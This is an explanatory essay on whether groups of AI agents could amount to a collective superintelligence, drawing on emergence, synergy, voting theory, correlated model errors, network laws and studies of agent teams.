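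A market raises the opposite problem, because its members interact and the result can be better informed than any of them. The price of wheat may reflect a drought known to one trader and a shipping delay known only to another, so the market may pass the best-member test for predicting the value of wheat. But a market fails on breadth, because all it produces is a price. It can't write a proof or plan a hospital, and if somebody in the market pays a mathematician for a proof, the mathematician does the work.

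A firm of AI agents might hire human specialists for whatever the agents do badly. If the specialists count as members, the firm has to do better than they would alone, and a firm that only forwards its tax questions to an excellent tax lawyer does no better than the lawyer. Still, hiring people shouldn't disqualify the firm, since human companies also buy expertise. The firm could reasonably be compared with human companies that can hire the same specialists. If it did far better than all of them in nearly every field, its advantage would come from the agents.

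The last case is one model that calls copies of itself, gives them parts of a problem and reads their answers. Although there is only one model, this is a group by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's definition, because one line of reasoning reads another's output. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubts that there is always a real boundary between one AI and many, and suggests imagining cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides would keep pursuing goals, there is a case for counting two AIs. Copies with their own tasks would probably pass this test.

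Since the copies are equally able, the group only has to beat one of them to pass the best-member test. A more informative test compares the group with one copy that can think for as long as all of them combined. A company might still sell the group as one product, and customers would reasonably think of it as one system, but it fits the claim about groups only if each copy falls short of superintelligence when it works alone.

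### Whether humanity already qualifies

Humanity has landed people on the Moon, which no individual could have done, and large companies make products that none of their employees fully understands. If "superintelligent" only means more capable than any person, humanity and large companies have been superintelligent for a long time, and it would be unsurprising that a group of AI agents could be too.

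Bostrom avoids this by fixing the threshold at the abilities of the early twenty-first century, including those of organisations. Present-day humanity doesn't count as a superintelligence because it can't vastly outperform itself, although Bostrom accepts that it might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people used stone tools. The fixed date also prevents companies that now rely on AI from raising the threshold. At Anthropic, agents already work more hours than the employees do, so if the threshold rose with the best current organisations, we would partly be comparing groups of agents with other groups of agents.

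The drawback is that "superintelligent" now means different levels of ability for different kinds of system. A single mind could far exceed any individual person, which is the usual meaning of the word, and still fall short of what Bostrom requires of a collective. But the higher threshold suits the worry behind the claim. People check the work of powerful systems through institutions, and those institutions would struggle to check a group of agents that outperformed them at almost everything.

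The comparison with companies is still a reason not to expect too much from a group just because it counts as a superintelligence. Companies have been more capable than individuals for centuries without rapidly making themselves more intelligent. One reason may be that they are slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but the company as a whole contributes only the procedures and incentives it worked out beforehand, perhaps over months or years. A group of fast AI agents might be able to redesign those procedures while the theft was still happening.

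## What emergence means and how it is measured

A group of agents can do more than one agent simply because it is bigger. People who say that intelligence "emerges" from a group usually mean more than this, but the word has several meanings. In the broadest sense, a property is emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't. Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties by this definition, so it is too broad to be useful.

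### Weak and strong emergence

A better example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to one rule. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. One pattern of five living cells, the "glider", returns to its original shape every four steps, but one cell further along the diagonal. It looks like an object crossing the grid, although no cell moves and the rule contains nothing about movement.

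*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses this game to illustrate a narrower definition. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but can be derived only by simulating the system. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads wildly and throws off gliders. There is no known shortcut for telling whether it will grow forever, so people had to run it, and they found that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

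A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little evidence that any science needs it.

The claim about superintelligence needs only weak emergence. Everything a group of AI agents does follows from its models, software, messages and outside inputs. An engineer who recorded all of these, including the random numbers the models use to choose words, could in principle run the group again and get the same result, but the rerun would take about as much computation as the original. If there is no shortcut, a company can't learn what its agents will do together by examining them one at a time, and has to run the group, preferably in a safe environment.

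### Surprise, addition and sudden jumps

Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely than Bedau, as something unexpected given the rules for the parts. On that definition, a glider might stop being emergent once you have seen a few. Bedau's definition doesn't depend on the observer, since even a being with unlimited computing speed would still have to simulate the system. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some philosophers, including Wilson, object that this definition still concerns what people can know rather than how the world is. Either way, surprise is poor evidence that a group of agents has a new ability, because a company that has never run its agents together will be surprised by things that brief testing would have shown.

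A large total output is also poor evidence of emergence. The million copies in the earlier example, each working on its own mathematical problem, get a lot done in total, but nothing has emerged.

AI researchers also speak of "emergent abilities" when a model suddenly becomes good at something as it gets larger. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the choice of metric can create such jumps. The same could happen with groups of agents. Suppose a task passes through ten agents in turn and fails if any of them makes a mistake. If each agent's reliability improves from 80% to 95%, the chain's success rate rises from 11% to 60%. On a graph, this might look as if the group had suddenly learned to cooperate, even though each agent had only become somewhat more reliable.

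### Information that no agent has alone

Riedl and Rosas want a criterion that doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance, and they propose synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. In the simplest example, agents A and B each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits differ (computer scientists call this "exclusive or", or XOR):

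| A's bit | B's bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

If you learn that A holds a 1, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because B's bit is equally likely to be either. The same is true if you see only B's bit. Seeing both bits gives you the answer for certain, which is exactly one bit of information. If Y is the answer, then I(A; Y) = 0 and I(B; Y) = 0, but I(A, B; Y) = 1.

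In general, the information that two agents have about an answer splits into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In the example, the whole bit is synergistic. If A and B instead held copies of the same bit, and the question was what that bit is, all the information would be redundant. Redundancy makes a group robust because either agent could disappear without any loss, whereas losing one agent destroys all the synergistic information. Synergy is also a problem for anyone who audits the agents separately, since neither bit alone gives any information about the answer.

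Riedl and Rosas infer that perfectly synchronised copies can't produce synergy. The members have to differ, though copies of one model can differ if they have different roles or receive different inputs.

Riedl and Rosas say that a system is emergent only if it has synergy about outcomes that matter for its task. Even a single XOR gate on a computer chip fully meets this condition, and Chalmers lists XOR gates among the trivial cases that a good definition should exclude. Synergy also occurs inside individual language models. Riedl and Rosas describe work that found it mostly in the middle layers, where removing synergistic components hurt performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. So synergy can't by itself make a group more intelligent, or harder to understand, than one model.

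It is also difficult to measure. There are only three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to add a rule, and they disagree about which one. One common rule sets the redundant part equal to the amount the less informative agent knows. Suppose A and B hold independent bits and the question is what both bits are. Intuitively, each agent contributes one unique bit. The rule instead gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, even though the agents share no information. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of agents that the full calculation is already impractical with six. Researchers therefore usually look at agents in pairs or threes, and may miss anything that takes more agents.

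### A guessing game for ten agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number, and the group won if the sum matched a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. They learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

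Identical agents do badly at this. Say the target is 60 and all ten guess 5. The sum of 50 is too low, so they all go up to 7, and now 70 is too high. The group can keep overshooting and undershooting for a long time unless some members react differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One test for synergy compared how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the separate guesses do:

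S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and t is the round. A positive S suggests that the group as a whole contains predictive information that its members don't contain separately.

After corrections for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance alone should produce. The evidence is strong only when Riedl combines the groups. It suggests that groups like these tend to have some synergy, but it rarely shows that a particular group does.

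The instruction to think about others changed the groups' behaviour most. The current guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in that condition. But the three guesses together predicted it hardly better than the best two did, so Riedl attributes the new stability to alignment between pairs rather than to anything more complex.

The groups with this instruction did not win significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone was associated with success, but groups with both did better, which makes sense if a team needs different roles and a common aim. In preliminary runs with three to fifteen agents, each additional member lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. Riedl did not test whether a team beats a single agent. One agent choosing the whole sum could halve the remaining range after every answer, so the game is difficult mainly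 because ten agents each control only part of the sum.

### How agents settle on a convention

In Riedl's game the whole group has a goal. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) removed the group goal in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They ran a "naming game" with 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its own last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population.

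With all four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. Three of the models reached this point by round 15, and populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents had a reason to match their partners, but nobody asked them to form a convention shared by agents that had never met.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good and should have won equally often. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time when their memory was empty, statistically no different from chance. By the third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time. M's lead then reinforced itself, because agents met M more often in successful rounds.

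The preference came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. So each agent had the bias from the start, but it appeared only once the agent had a history of playing with others. A tester could have found it in a single agent by supplying the right history, but if agents remember five interactions, there are 1,024 possible histories with two letters and ten billion with ten.

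Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. Similar experiments with people suggest about 25% of the group. For the AI agents, the share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used.

The follow-up paper *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents. According to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, interaction could strengthen a preference the agents already had, create one among neutral agents, or lead a population to the word its members individually disliked. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to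 around ten thousand. A test with twenty agents may therefore be a poor guide to how two thousand would behave. According to City St George's, the London university where Baronchelli works, safety evaluators who look at groups at all look at one fixed size.

### A rule borrowed from magnets

Agents can reach agreement even without a reward for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave half of a group one meaningless label, such as "k", and the other half another, such as "z". One agent at a time then saw every other agent's current label and chose a label for itself. It had no memory, and the prompt didn't ask it to agree.

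Almost all the models followed the same rule. Let m be the lead of k over z as a share of the group, so that m = 0.2 if 30 of 50 agents support k. The probability that an agent chooses k is then roughly

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, describes how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it always joins the larger side.

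In the group with 30 supporters of k, if β is 2, each agent that chooses again picks k with a probability of 69%, so k's support tends to grow towards 34 or 35, and then further. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the lead shrinks. The turning point is β = 1. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others while heat randomly disturbs it. A high β corresponds to a low temperature, at which the atoms line up.

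For all agents to agree within a reasonable time, rather than just form a stable majority, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models also follow the majority less strongly when the list gets longer, so β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for agreement rises. The largest group that could reach agreement was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree and the researchers repeatedly split them by opinion, the resulting groups became stable only once they were small.

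*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that every model followed the same law. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, because it sometimes went against a small majority. The law also failed when the labels were "yes" and "no", because the models favored "yes" too strongly. De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with the roughly 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain, but the comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships to maintain and only had to read a list.

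Because the agents have no memory, someone could estimate β by showing one agent many lists, then use the formula to predict whether a whole group will agree without ever running it. That agreement would not be weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense. A group's behaviour can be easier to predict than that of its members, at least when the members have only two options.

De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the results don't show agents working together on complex tasks. Agreement can even be harmful, since a group that follows its majority will do so even when the majority is wrong.

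### When copying amounts to learning

Copying is more useful when it carries some information about quality. A honey bee that has inspected a possible nest site returns to the swarm and dances, longer for a better site. Other bees follow the first dance they come across, inspect that site, and dance in turn. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence mentioned earlier between a simplified swarm of this kind and one agent that learns by trial and error.

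Let πₐ be the share of bees that currently favour site a, qₐ the site's quality, and v the average quality over all the bees' current choices. In each round, the share changes by

Δπₐ = πₐ(qₐ − v)/v

Suppose two sites have qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and half the bees favour each. The average quality is 0.6, so the better site's share of the bees grows from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, even though no bee has compared the two sites.

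A single gambler facing several slot machines chooses machine a with probability πₐ. After each play, the gambler raises the probability of the machine just used, by an amount that depends on the payout, and lowers the others so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Soma and colleagues show that, for one such learning rule, the same equation gives the average change in these probabilities. Each bee's visit to a site corresponds to one play, so the swarm is like a gambler who can make hundreds of plays at once.

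The proof assumes infinitely many bees that all follow the same rule and mix so thoroughly that each one meets a fair sample of the rest. In simulations with ten sites, 500 bees were enough to follow the equation closely and find the best site, while much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. Pure copying can't bring back a site once every bee has abandoned it, which is a problem if conditions change. Real bees avoid this by occasionally choosing a site without following a dance.

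This is a real case of a group that learns although its members only copy. But the group can only pick the best option from a fixed list. It can't come up with new ones, and computer scientists already have better methods for the same problem. Ananthaswamy also discusses 1,200 OpenAI agents from July 2026, but the proof doesn't extend to them because they could reason and write to each other instead of just copying.

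For AI agents, a more convincing argument may play the role of a longer dance. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, discussion made the communities more accurate, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This is closer to collective intelligence than agreeing on a letter is, although a community that improves this way can still do no better than its best member. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved opinions to the right.

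## How ability could grow with the number of agents

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form almost half a million, but a group's ability doesn't necessarily grow much faster than its size. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may increase with the number of agents and connections, but they don't give a formula. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have several, with results that range from explosive growth to almost none, depending on what the extra agents are supposed to do.

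### The value of a network

The most optimistic formulas describe network effects, the changes that come from adding members and connections. In *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe recalls using one of them on a slide around 1980 to win over early adopters of Ethernet, a technology for linking computers. Each of n members can connect to n − 1 others, which makes roughly n² connections. If all connections are equally valuable, doubling the number of members makes the network about four times as valuable.

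Reed's law counts possible groups instead of pairs. Each member can be in or out of a group, so n members can form about 2ⁿ groups, and each new member doubles the number. Sarnoff's law, at the other extreme, applies to broadcasting, where the audience only receives and the value grows in proportion to n.

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argue that the value of a communication network with n members grows like n log n, which is faster than n but slower than n², because some connections are worth more than others. If a member's most useful contact is worth 1, the next ½, the next ⅓, and so on, then the network is worth about log n to each member and n log n in total.

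| Rule | Value grows like | Growth from 10 to 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | 2 times |
| Odlyzko and Tilly | n log n | 2.6 times |
| Metcalfe | n² | 4 times |
| Reed | 2ⁿ | 1,024 times |

The difference matters to companies deciding whether to connect their networks. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives the example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. Connecting them doubles their total value under Metcalfe's law but adds only 5% under n log n. Odlyzko and Tilly repeated their argument with Bob Briscoe in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006). The law had encouraged investors in the internet bubble to chase growth and neglect profits. The dispute continues in the essay *Metcalfe's Law*, which calls the n log n arguments poor and points out that companies like Facebook and Tencent became much more valuable as they grew, roughly as Metcalfe guessed.

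Whichever formula is right, it estimates what a network is worth to the people who use it or own it. A telephone is more useful if it can reach more people, but connecting a million telephones doesn't produce a better idea than any of the callers had. Adding users doesn't always make a network much more useful, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* points out that an average American's phone service would hardly improve if everyone in China and India got a telephone, and that people who send junk email make the network worse for everyone else. *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, by a referee of the 2006 article, goes further and argues that noise and an unmanageable number of serious messages can eventually make a network less valuable as it grows.

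Twenty AI agents can form more than a million different teams, but most of those teams would be useless, and somebody would have to find the good ones. A connection between agents makes the group more capable only if something useful passes through it, and it can also spread mistakes. How ability grows with the number of agents therefore depends on what they do with their connections.

### Voting

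The simplest thing they can do is vote. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose there are two options, an odd number of voters n, and each voter independently has the same probability p of being right. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. On average, 61 of the 101 will be right, and 51 are enough, so they lose only after an unusually bad run of mistakes. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic works against them, and the majority is right about 2% of the time.

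This theorem makes large groups look almost infallible only because it assumes that voters err independently. If 101 people have all read the same misleading article, they are likely to make the same mistake, and counting all their votes does little to correct it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

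Statisticians have a formula for this, which they developed for surveys because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the voters are always wrong together. Then n voters are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 101 voters are worth 4.8, or about five, and five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only about 68% of the time. Adding more voters hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which in this case is 5.

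Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula is exact for estimating average accuracy, but that a vote needs separate treatment. In this example, the formula is still a good approximation for the vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a more exact model, in which each question has its own hidden probability that a voter gets it right. On some questions that probability is below one half, so a larger jury is even more likely to be wrong. If the average probability is 60% and the correlation is 0.2, even an infinitely large jury would be right only about 67% of the time under this model.

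### How often models make the same mistakes

For AI models, the correlation is usually higher than 0.2. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. In two similar tests, the best model clearly beat the majority vote.

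When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found only about two effective votes when the models compared chatbot replies and the correct choice was clear. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

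Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if different companies had built them on different designs. This could be partly because they already answer the easy questions correctly, and the questions they still miss tend to mislead every model.

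As a result, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other, so they could outvote those that were right. The most extreme case of shared error is in *Unanimously Bullish*, where Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

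Buying models from different companies helps less than it seems it should. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false statements, mainly by training simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepted 10% of false claims, that change would reduce the share accepted by both only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate at the higher correlation would reduce it to 2.0%. In the actual tests, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing the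 more accurate checker therefore usually matters more than choosing one from a different company.

All of these tests have agents answer the same question, which is where correlated errors do the most damage. The tests don't rule out gains from dividing up a job, because agents doing different tasks, such as translation and accounting, don't need independent answers to the same question.

### Many attempts at one problem

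Extra agents can also try a hard problem separately, in the hope that one of them solves it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 500. A group can therefore do something that any one member almost always fails to do. For research, this is more promising than voting, because one correct proof is enough even if 99 other agents failed.

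But the 1% has to be the chance of solving this particular problem. If a model solves 1% of all problems every time and can never solve the others, a hundred attempts still solve only 1%. Real models fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a small 2024 model, Llama 3 8B, whose attempts at mathematics problems succeeded 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick prove that when problems differ in difficulty, a formula that treats them as equally hard always overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts.

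A second difficulty is choosing the right attempt. With enough attempts, Llama answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once, but a majority vote over its answers was right on only about 43%. When a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. If the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, the correct answer will sometimes win a vote among ten attempts by luck, but it will almost never win among a thousand.

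A good checker avoids this, but it has to be very good if correct answers are rare. Let τ be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the group submits a random answer from those the checker accepted, Iyengar shows that its success rate can never exceed

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones lets through 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. A group that can't tell these apart has only about a 50% chance of submitting a correct answer, and a million more attempts wouldn't improve it. Reducing the checker's false acceptances to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 91%.

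Having more AI models check each answer may not achieve this, since they tend to miss the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. The models companies now use would solve most of these problems at the first attempt, so the percentages are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any problem hard enough that attempts rarely succeed. Repeated attempts should help most in areas like formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, and less with questions such as whether a business strategy will work.

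### Specialists and different methods

A group can also gain ability by adding agents with skills it lacks. In principle the gain is easy to calculate, because the group can do any task that at least one member can do, provided each task reaches the right member. Adding a second copy of a tax specialist makes the group faster but gives it no new skill.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models in a group fail on the same share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Across 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Measuring how often two models fail together therefore doesn't show how often all of them will.

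Finding the right member is also hard. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect dispatcher that always chose the right model would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to do the dispatching, but they gained almost nothing over the best model, because it is rarely possible to tell from a question which of the leading models will get it right. A language model given the same job sent every question to the model that was best overall. Dispatching is easier when the agents differ in obvious ways, for example if only one can read medical scans. The limit of 1 − β applies only if the group picks one member's finished answer. Agents that build on each other's partial results can solve a problem that all of them would have failed alone.

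The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page tried to capture this in a theorem of 2004, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Imagine agents that take turns improving a computer program. One rewrites slow loops, another reduces memory use, and each stops when its own method finds nothing more to change. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- No agent ever makes the program worse.
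- Each agent gets stuck on some programs before reaching the best version.
- Whenever the program falls short of the best version, at least one agent in the pool can improve it.
- One agent is the best on average, and several copies of it do no better than one.

A team containing every kind of agent therefore always reaches the best version, while a team of copies of the best agent sometimes gets stuck before reaching it. A large enough team drawn at random will almost certainly contain every kind.

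In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson considers this result close to a restatement of its assumptions. She illustrates the proof with six kinds of agent. Fifty agents drawn at random almost certainly include all six kinds, but the best fifty out of 10,000 are all copies of the same agent. The random team wins because the other team has no variety. Thompson objects that employers can't clone their job applicants.

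AI companies can run fifty copies of the best available model, but such a group is much like the losing team in the theorem. The copies can still behave differently, but measurements of correlated errors suggest that they may get stuck in many of the same places. The theorem also assumes that some agent can always make the next improvement, which is doubtful for AI. Chen's 17 problems, on which 67 models all failed, suggest that this isn't always true even for school mathematics. For an unsolved scientific problem, nobody knows in advance whether it is true.

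Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which simple search programs looked for the highest value among 2,000 points. A team of ten programs picked at random did better than a team of the ten best individual programs out of 6,840. Thompson got the same result, but found that teams chosen to be as different as possible did worse than a typical random team. That suggests the advantage came from randomness rather than diversity itself. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values the point about randomness. Either way, differences among a team's members help only if they include a method that the problem needs.

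### What additional agents cost

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels between pairs. These are the same connections that Metcalfe counted as benefits, but each of them can also take up time. Suppose every agent spends 1% of its time keeping in touch with each of the others. The group's useful output, measured in full-time agents, is then

n(1 − 0.01(n − 1))

Fifty agents do the work of about 25, which is the most this group can achieve at any size. With 101 agents, each agent spends the whole day reading and writing messages, so no work gets done.

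Organisations limit the number of communication channels by restricting who talks to whom. If a thousand agents each report to one orchestrator, they need a thousand channels, instead of the 499,500 needed for every pair to talk directly. But if each agent sends back one page, the orchestrator has a thousand pages to read, and the other agents won't learn anything it overlooks. Intermediate agents can summarise the pages first, but each summary leaves something out.

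There is also a limit that better communication can't remove. If a share s of a job has to happen one step at a time and the rest can be divided perfectly among n agents, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be divided among agents, then ten agents finish it in 19 hours, a hundred in about 11, and a thousand in just over 10. Even infinitely many agents would be only ten times as fast as one. To finish in under 10 hours, an engineer has to shorten the part that can't be divided, for example by using a faster model or avoiding some of the steps.

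Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. A laboratory with a thousand agents would probably test more ideas instead of testing the same ones faster. If most of the extra work can be divided among the agents, total output can keep growing. Whether this growth leads to greater intelligence depends on the ideas being tested. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that so far extra agents have been more useful for speed than for solving harder problems.

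Someone also has to check the results. If an agent needs a minute to produce an answer and a person needs ten minutes to check it, a hundred agents produce about two working days of checking every minute. AI checkers are faster, but their agreement is weak evidence if they make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no answer key, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. In the models' own answers, after correction for their tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of their shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test can't distinguish from correct answers.

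### Why copies of an AI differ from human colleagues

Communication may take much less time and effort among AI agents than among people. Agents exchange information faster and, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, may need fewer layers of managers. An agent can also pass all its notes in seconds to a copy of itself that can already interpret them, while a new employee may need weeks to learn what a project is about.

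This can make the best group size much larger. If each connection took 0.01% of an agent's time instead of 1%, useful output in the earlier example would peak at about 5,000 agents instead of 50. Formulas that fit human offices may therefore give estimates that are far too low for AI agents. Amdahl's law would still apply, though fast agents would also finish the indivisible steps sooner than people would.

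The more easily agents can share everything, the more alike their opinions become. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using teams of up to 30 agents that mostly ran on small models. On word problems with numerical answers, 30 copies of a model that reconsidered their answers without seeing each other's produced about as much variety as six independent agents. When the copies could read each other's answers, they produced less variety than two independent agents. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before communicating, so 30 debating agents were no more diverse than one. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on diversity.

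Thirty agents that agree after reading the same notes give little more reassurance than one. Their agreement does no harm when the answer is right, and agents writing different parts of the same program need to share their plans. But an orchestrator that needs an independent second opinion may have to keep some agents from seeing the others' conclusions, even though sharing them would take almost no effort.

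## What teams of AI agents achieve compared with one agent

Many tests of agent teams are poor evidence about teamwork, because the team also had different prompts, better tools or a bigger budget than the single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to change only how the agents were organised. The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one set of tasks and one design.

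### Five ways to organise the same model

The study used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic retired the oldest of its three in February 2026, so two of the six benchmarks cover only eight models. Each model worked in five designs:

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
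- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the parts and checks the results over several rounds.
- Decentralised: the agents debate as peers until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the other agents can also message each other.

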